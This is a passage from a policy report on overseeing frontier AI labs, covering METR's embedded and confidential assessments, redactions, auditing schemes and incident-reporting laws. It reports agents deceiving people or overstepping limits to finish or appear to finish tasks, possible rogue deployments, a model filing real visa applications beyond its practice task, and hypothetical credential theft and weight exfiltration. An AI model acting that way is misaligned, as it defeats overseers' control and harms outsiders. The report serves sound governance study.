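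Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. In August, before the inquiry began, Anthropic staff who were assembling records for METR came across transcripts that the search had missed. These led them to a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

As of 23 November, METR had not listed a report from the inquiry among its updates. If the eight weeks began in September, they had ended by then, so METR may have extended the work or may still be writing the report. Its absence does not suggest that METR found nothing or that Anthropic blocked the report.

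### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Federal rules require operators to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The NRC publishes most inspection reports. It also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant, so that inspectors don't become too attached to it.

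Inspectors with all these advantages still missed corrosion at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant.

The inspectors knew that boric acid kept fouling the air coolers in the containment building and that rust particles were clogging the filters of radiation monitors. In its 2004 report *Nuclear Regulation*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the NRC should have identified and prevented the problem. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and its inspectors did not recognise how important the signs were. Like the operator, they saw each one as a maintenance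 problem.

The operator, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, also misled the NRC. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that employees had knowingly given the regulator false information about the reactor's condition and the company's inspections. The reactor's lid was hard to see under insulation and dried acid, and even an inspector who walks through the building every day depends on the host's documents for anything they can't see.

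Some of the deference came from officials above the plant's inspectors. In the autumn of 2001, NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The agency instead let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that a desire to reduce the financial cost to FirstEnergy had driven much of that decision. The officials who made it worked at headquarters, so moving inspectors out of the plant would not have solved this problem.

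The lesson about expertise may be more useful for AI. A resident inspector at a lab would come across odd results every day, most of them harmless. To recognize the ones that matter, the inspector would need to know what a training method normally does to a model. Few people know this, and most of them work at labs or used to.

### Examiners inside large banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Large American banks host teams of examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, some of whom spend years covering the same bank. They can demand almost any internal record and see far more than METR can, but the public learns less from them because their findings are mostly confidential.

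Closer supervision seems to reduce risk at banks. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts. The largest banks' loans were less risky, and the banks did not grow more slowly or earn less. The study measured supervisors' attention in general, so it does not isolate the effect of having examiners on site.

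The financial crisis of 2008 exposed weaknesses in this arrangement. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had failed to act on the risks. Beim's confidential report, which became public through the official inquiry into the crisis, found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were less aggressive in looking for problems and less forceful in following them up. They also hesitated to contradict their superiors. One interviewee told Beim's team that they had seen "capture", in which regulators come to share the outlook of those they regulate, set in within three weeks of starting the job.

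Carmen Segarra's experience suggests that the problem outlasted the report. The New York Fed hired Segarra as an examiner in 2011, placed her at Goldman Sachs and fired her about seven months later. She said she had refused to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded her colleagues, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, a colleague worried after a meeting about a questionable deal that criticism might discourage Goldman from disclosing similar deals.

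The investigators at OpenAI had almost the same worry. It should matter less for bank examiners, because the law lets them demand the information anyway. METR has no such power. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison with banking is therefore misleading, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges suggests that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

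METR has tried to limit its dependence on AI companies by relying on donations, taking no money from the companies and refusing donations from frontier lab employees, though it uses large amounts of free tokens. Money is probably a smaller problem than access. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and this does less harm than one might expect because the companies can't refuse to pay. Labs, by contrast, can decline to invite METR back, and METR acknowledged in its November assessment that it could lose access if it criticised redactions.

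The placements have some value even though Gyges is right about authority. METR has publicly reported that it disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold, that Anthropic cancelled a planned check, and that OpenAI kept important periods out of scope. An evaluator who had fully adopted the host's outlook would have left some of that out. A law that guaranteed access would let evaluators go further, because the lab could no longer end the visit.

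In the hypothetical case of a training method that makes a model hide its mistakes, an embedded evaluator is more likely than a government tester to hear about the finding. Under Anthropic's October terms, a researcher could mention it to someone from METR at the next desk. OpenAI's terms would have put the question of how training had produced the behaviour out of scope. Anthropic might still argue that details of the method belonged to a protected category. Even then, METR could warn other labs that a model had learned to hide its mistakes, and say whether it thought Anthropic was right to withhold the rest.

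## Assessors who are shown confidential evidence

Outsiders can also assess a lab without working on its premises. The lab shows them internal documents under a confidentiality agreement and answers their questions in writing or in interviews. They then publish their judgement but withhold most of the evidence for it. Investors have long accepted something similar from financial auditors, who sign off a company's accounts after examining records that shareholders never see.

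The assessor also has to protect that evidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Most of METR's staff therefore can't check how their colleagues interpreted the evidence.

### Four companies and one report

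The most ambitious example so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It covers 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information on what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of the full document, adds that each company answered a detailed questionnaire.

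METR combined this with its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

Some of the evidence could only have come from the companies. They told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which matters because such training could make the reasoning a poor guide to what a model is doing. They also supplied information on the models' architecture, from which METR concluded that none of the models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR could partly test that conclusion by measuring how well the models performed without written reasoning, but it had to rely on the companies' word about training.

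METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose about it. METR wrote the public report from this material and released it on 19 May. The companies received a draft a week earlier and could comment on it but had no right to block publication. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against a company trying to find and shut them down. It expected this to change substantially within months. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

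METR's timing improved on that of government testing. METR assessed each company as a whole at a fixed date, so a model qualified if staff were using it, whether or not the company planned to sell it. A lab with the hypothetical training method, which makes a model hide its mistakes, would have had to let METR test that model if it was the lab's most capable one. METR could have read the model's reasoning and asked about any monitoring problems. Because METR let companies anonymise what they disclosed, it could have used its public report to warn the other three labs without naming the one that had made the discovery.

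### What METR gave up for this access

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability". A company could withdraw without METR telling the public, at any point before the company approved the release of its non-public information. A company could therefore have read an unfavourable private report and then withdrawn. Four companies finished the pilot, but readers cannot tell whether any others started it.

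METR's homepage lists Amazon among the companies with which METR has piloted risk assessments, although Amazon does not appear in the report. The listing may well refer to separate work, but a reader can't rule out that Amazon took part in the work the report covers and was left out.

The companies could also remove any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It did not flag the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

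METR's wish to stay on good terms with the companies also influenced the text. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. A careful editor might cut such claims anyway, so readers probably lost little. They lost more because METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. It found that monitoring systems varied in quality, and a regulator or customer would want to know whose were worst.

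METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video recorded in May, Rob Wiblin looked forward to it starting within a few months. By 5 December METR's homepage featured its November assessment of Anthropic but no second multi-company report. The work may be under way, since the first report came out nine weeks after its assessment window closed. If the terms are the same as before, a company could have pulled out without outsiders knowing.

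### Checking a lab's own argument

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company presents an argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. Checking such an argument takes less time than building one, but the company decides which questions to answer.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage Anthropic's work or otherwise act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its internal teams, sample data from its tests and the evidence it had used to rule out dangerous autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees, asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, and had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions METR's judgement depended on. The answers to the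 checklist remain unpublished.

The review agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of the review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version raises 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime. The public therefore got a better risk report but a less complete account of the disagreement.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions. In one answer, it said that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them. It also said that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected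 errors.

Elsewhere, the review says only that private correspondence resolved an issue. For instance, METR had complained that Anthropic had not explained why the new model refused fewer requests to help with safety research. METR withdrew the complaint after Anthropic explained this privately, but the review does not include the explanation.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the judgement about the model's capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had become too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomy.

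The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. METR pointed out that the answers were compatible with a very wide range of risk.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff were told that the survey was one of the main inputs on whether to rule out a higher danger level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not contact colleagues whose answers implied less risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

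Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. Its private correspondence with METR showed that one of them had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic was expected to correct the wording. The error is small, but readers could not have found it from the public report.

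METR accepted the risk report's conclusion but found the evidence in it inadequate. It relied mostly on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model and the fact that customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating any important field of research. An assessor would not have evidence from customer use for a model that stays inside the lab.

The review was also slow compared with the pace of development. METR officially began it on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview a month before publication, and the review did not apply to it.

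### Reading a redaction statement

METR attaches a statement to its recent assessments explaining what the lab was entitled to redact and whether the missing material mattered. In the two sabotage reviews, it judged the redactions by their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons for them, the balance between commercial and public interests, and whether the hidden passages were relevant to any disagreement between METR and Anthropic.

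METR considered the redactions in the 2025 report justified on balance, but recommended summarising some of the hidden material. In response, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, but it did not publish the estimate.

The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. These objections are minor, which gives some assurance that Anthropic was not using the redactions to hide a scandal. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the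 other information it had disclosed in correspondence.

The statements give different levels of assurance. In May, METR reported that, except where the text said otherwise, no hidden information was important to its conclusions about the four companies. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reported no redactions, but they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the speed of its research. Readers could follow much of the argument in the May report but had to rely largely on METR's judgement in the November one.

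The secrecy is a problem because experts could disagree about the hidden evidence. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous. In Bot Mutiny's summary of the public part of the analysis, estimates of how fast benchmark scores were rising ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method. Most of the team settled on roughly two, probably based partly on material that nobody else can examine.

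Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a better argument than most appeals to trade secrecy, because even people who want AI development to slow down have reason not to spread methods that speed it up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence without making it public.

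Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face incident, had argued for a higher standard in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that readers must trust an evaluator not to lie, but wants them to see enough evidence to reach their own view on hard scientific questions. Publishing that evidence would expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the labs. It would also help researchers at other labs. They learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy it. The November assessment fell well short of this standard, at least in the part that mattered most to METR.

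### A review written by Claude

Anthropic used an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of its August 2026 risk report. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

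Claude first disclosed its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still published the report.

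A review like this can compare a draft with far more of a company's records than a visiting expert could read in a week, without requiring trade secrets to leave the company. Outsiders learned from this one that the draft was missing an important incident and that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the official risk estimate. The public would probably not have learned about either from the risk report alone.

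The review can't show that the reviewer was independent, because Anthropic trained the model, gave it its instructions and decided whether to publish the result. Nobody outside the company can repeat the review with a different prompt or find out what 24 minutes of searching missed. The criticisms in it are some evidence against a whitewash. But the reviewer was judging whether Anthropic had been open about models hiding their mistakes, and if Claude models tended to play down each other's misbehaviour, this review could have the same flaw.

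Some of these weaknesses would disappear if an outside assessor ran the review. Brundage and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for auditors to see directly. The assessor could then choose the model and write the instructions, though the lab would still control the records.

The same risk report showed that records have gaps too. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The roughly 50,000 people with access generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging. The company later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February estimate of the risk from very low to low.

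METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even if it had, it might not have found the problem, because the report did not discuss the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Assessors who read a lab's own documents will tend to miss risks that the lab has overlooked.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

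The paper recommends Level 1, which it equates with the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach Level 2, where auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at Level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

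METR's report on the four companies had some features of Level 2, since it covered whole companies and used a lot of non-public information. But it depended on the companies' answers, and a determined lab could have misled METR. No published assessment of a frontier lab should therefore persuade a reader who suspects fraud. Fraud is hard to detect, and even financial auditors often miss it despite having legal powers and a century of practice.

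The paper also recommends that audit findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. This would have suited the review of Opus 4.6, which METR published after a newer model had overtaken that one. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive full, unredacted reports, so at least one reader with power over the company could see the evidence. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess labs, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits, though this doesn't make the scale less useful.

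Two California bills from 2025 proposed a formal role for the state in such work. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state approve private organisations to verify that AI developers met safety standards. In its 2025 form, the bill would give developers that passed some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would let the public report them for misconduct.

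The bills address different weaknesses. Legal protection would give labs a reason to submit to scrutiny, but also to look for the most lenient verifier. A register would make it easier to discipline dishonest auditors, but would not get auditors into a lab that preferred to keep its records closed.

### Who pays and who chooses

METR takes donations instead of fees from labs, but other assessors are ordinary contractors. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. No pooled fund existed for it to use.

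There is good evidence that the way assessors are paid affects how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment in 2013 on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

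The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the money. For AI, labs' power to choose their assessors may be the bigger problem, as METR's dependence on invitations suggests. Assigning assessors at random would be difficult because few organisations have the expertise, and rechecking their work would require a lab to open its records to a second team.

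Brundage and colleagues suggest more practical safeguards, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between labs and auditors. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accounting firms in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Anthropic already has an internal alternative in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported that it had not done so by mid-August.

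Until such safeguards exist, readers have to judge the assessor from what it publishes. The review of the staff survey earns some trust because METR criticised Anthropic's evidence while the company could still veto publication. Readers can also check an assessor's forecasts against later events. METR warned in May that rogue deployments would probably become much harder to stop within months. The Hugging Face incident in July differed somewhat from what METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself for a test. The incident is weak evidence that METR had read the confidential material correctly, but an assessor that had reassured the public in May would have lost a good deal of credibility by August.

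## Incident reporting rules

Outside assessors can examine only what a lab invites them to examine. But where the law requires incident reporting, the lab must tell a government about certain kinds of events, even if they involve a model that nobody outside the company had heard of.

### How a reporting duty works

Legislators first have to define which events count. When one occurs, the company must send a report with certain contents to a named recipient by a deadline, usually counted from when the company discovers the event. Confidentiality rules determine who else may read the report. The recipient might file it away, ask questions, investigate, seek a penalty or warn other companies.

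In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They found that few systems both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them. These goals can conflict because a company that expects a fine has reason to report as little as it can.

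The definition of a reportable incident matters most, because companies look for ways around it. Some US states used to exempt encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Carmakers also exploited vagueness when the federal road safety regulator asked them for documents about defects, by denying that problems were related to safety. One later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

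### What California requires

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, nearly the same as those listed in the whistleblower chapter. Three of them require harm. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, or their theft or alteration, must result in death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk must have caused harm, which in practice means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, requires no harm, but it must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

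The reporting duty is slightly narrower than the whistleblower chapter, which also covers tampering with weights that causes only property damage. It also applies only to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Researchers often try new methods on smaller models first, and the law encourages but does not require reports on those models.

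The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may add to the report later but doesn't have to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which proposes changes to SB 53, points out that the statute gives the Office no power to demand a technical investigation.

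Members of the public can report incidents too. For example, a company could file a report if it found a lab's model inside its network. However, the Office is only required to review reports from developers.

The state must treat developers' reports much like employees' reports to the Attorney General. They are exempt from public records requests, and officials can share them within government, but the statute doesn't authorise officials to warn another lab. From 1 January 2027, the Office must also produce an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary may contain very little because there are so few frontier labs and the threshold is so high.

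Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million have the same duty to report, but SB 53's civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a centre-right American think tank, notes that California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York rewrote its law to bring it closer to California's. The EU's Code of Practice goes further.

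| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice | Annual anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office |
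| EU Code of Practice | A model's direct or indirect involvement in serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No public report required |

Illinois also requires independent audits of labs' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). An auditor might find an incident that the lab had failed to report.

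Companies that sign the EU Code must report much more information than California requires. They must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and include related data on near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. They must also send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The legal duty behind the Code is less clear. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but LawAI explains that legislators defined the term for finished AI systems, before adding rules for the underlying models. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical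 objects, so a cyberattack that only exposed data might not count. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither the guidelines nor the Code would bind a court.

### Three events under the rules

Suppose a model steals an engineer's credentials during a test and uses them to get around a restriction, but never leaves the lab's network. Nobody is hurt, so in California only the rule on deception could apply. The lab would have to report the theft if the model had deceived it to get past its controls, the test was not designed to provoke the deception, and the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. A lab could reasonably decide that one theft of credentials did not demonstrate such an increase. The result would probably be the same under New York's rule. In the EU, the lab would have to report the theft only if it counted as a serious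 cybersecurity breach, and LawAI says it is unclear whether near misses are covered.

If a model breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone, deception is the only likely trigger for a mandatory report in California, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion. State officials said that even the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU Code would probably require a report within five days. LawAI argues that the Code's wording covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since the Commission's examples include models copying their own weights out of a secure environment. Labs can dispute whether the AI Act covers internal models, but if a model on the EU market also took part in the attack, LawAI thinks the report would have to cover both models.

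A milder version of this has already happened. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October. Nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model injured anyone or deceived Anthropic, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report.

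If thieves stole a frontier model's weights and used the model in an attack that injured someone, all three sets of rules would require a report, but at different times. In California, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it results in injury or death, so a lab could know about it for months before the 15-day reporting period began. Under the EU Code, the theft itself would start a five-day reporting period.

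### Where to set the threshold

SB 53's threshold was deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists an amendment to the bill that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". New York made a similar change. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered stolen or escaped weights, models acting without a user's request, and critical failures of a lab's controls, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law replaced that definition with categories like California's.

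Requiring reports only after harm has occurred keeps them few and easy to justify, but it misses most warnings. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to one. If AI incidents followed the hospital pattern, a rule limited to major harm would capture fewer than one in a hundred. A harm threshold is poorly suited to SB 53's stated aim of alerting the government when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public, because a lab would usually see signs of such capabilities well before anyone was injured.

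If the reporting threshold is low, engineers and lawyers at the lab have to examine and describe even trivial events, and officials may miss the serious reports among them. The tens of thousands of cases that Axios reported in September give an idea of the scale. If California received 20,000 reports a year and analysts spent an hour on each, it would need about ten full-time analysts. A state could afford that, but an hour is little time to understand what an agent did over millions of tokens.

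A low reporting threshold can still be precise. LawAI proposes that labs report certain events whether or not they cause harm, including any unauthorised access to unreleased weights, any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any case of a model getting around its developer's controls. Whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is open to dispute, but it is usually possible to establish whether a model left its sandbox. Read literally, though, the last category would include many trivial events in tests. The state would probably have to accept those in batches, with counts and a few examples, and require individual reports only for events that affected outsiders.

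A lower threshold would also do little if labs didn't look for incidents. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a lab that searches its logs less thoroughly has less to report. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the July incident, developers quickly found similar, previously unknown incidents at other firms. LawAI would therefore require labs to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including small ones and those still in training, because more efficient training will produce dangerous models below the 10²⁶ threshold.

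California may expand its incident reporting rules. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, asked officials to recommend a definition covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations, released two months later, include expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to change the statute.

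A federal reporting system may arrive sooner. In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Michael will face the same choice of threshold, since "immediately" sets a deadline but doesn't define an incident. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal rule or guidance document instead of the law's own requirements, but only if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict.

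### Near-miss reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

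The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975 to collect and share such warnings. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has run the system since 1976. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The system has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years.

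Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports. NASA's analysts read each one and may call the reporter with questions. They remove the names and send the reporter back the identifying part of the form as proof of filing. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes reports in a searchable database and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter, so a pilot at one airline can learn from a mistake at another.

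The FAA gives limited immunity to people who report incidents. It can still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. It is valuable partly because a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have noticed on radar. Filing a report takes little effort and can spare the pilot a penalty if the FAA investigates.

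An American railway version of the system had much less success. NASA runs it too and promises confidentiality, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral operator and confidentiality are evidently not enough when companies can decide whether their staff take part.

### When a few companies hold all the records

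A lab that doesn't report a near miss is usually less likely to be found out than a pilot, whose aircraft controllers can see on radar. If an agent escapes a sandbox but touches no outside system, the only evidence may be in the lab's own logs. Immunity gives a lab little reason to report an incident it doesn't expect anyone to discover. GovAI recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect labs that report early and candidly. These would probably work best for incidents that affect outsiders, because the victim might report them first.

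Independent witnesses also make it possible to check how complete the reports are. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff often added details about collisions others had reported. Nobody could make a similar estimate for near misses inside AI labs, because outsiders have no second set of records to compare with the lab's.

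Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have reported a confusing runway sign, but a report about an unusual training method could have come from only a handful of companies, and perhaps only one team. Wei and Heim add that competition may discourage AI companies from sharing information, and that unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, barely exist in the AI industry.

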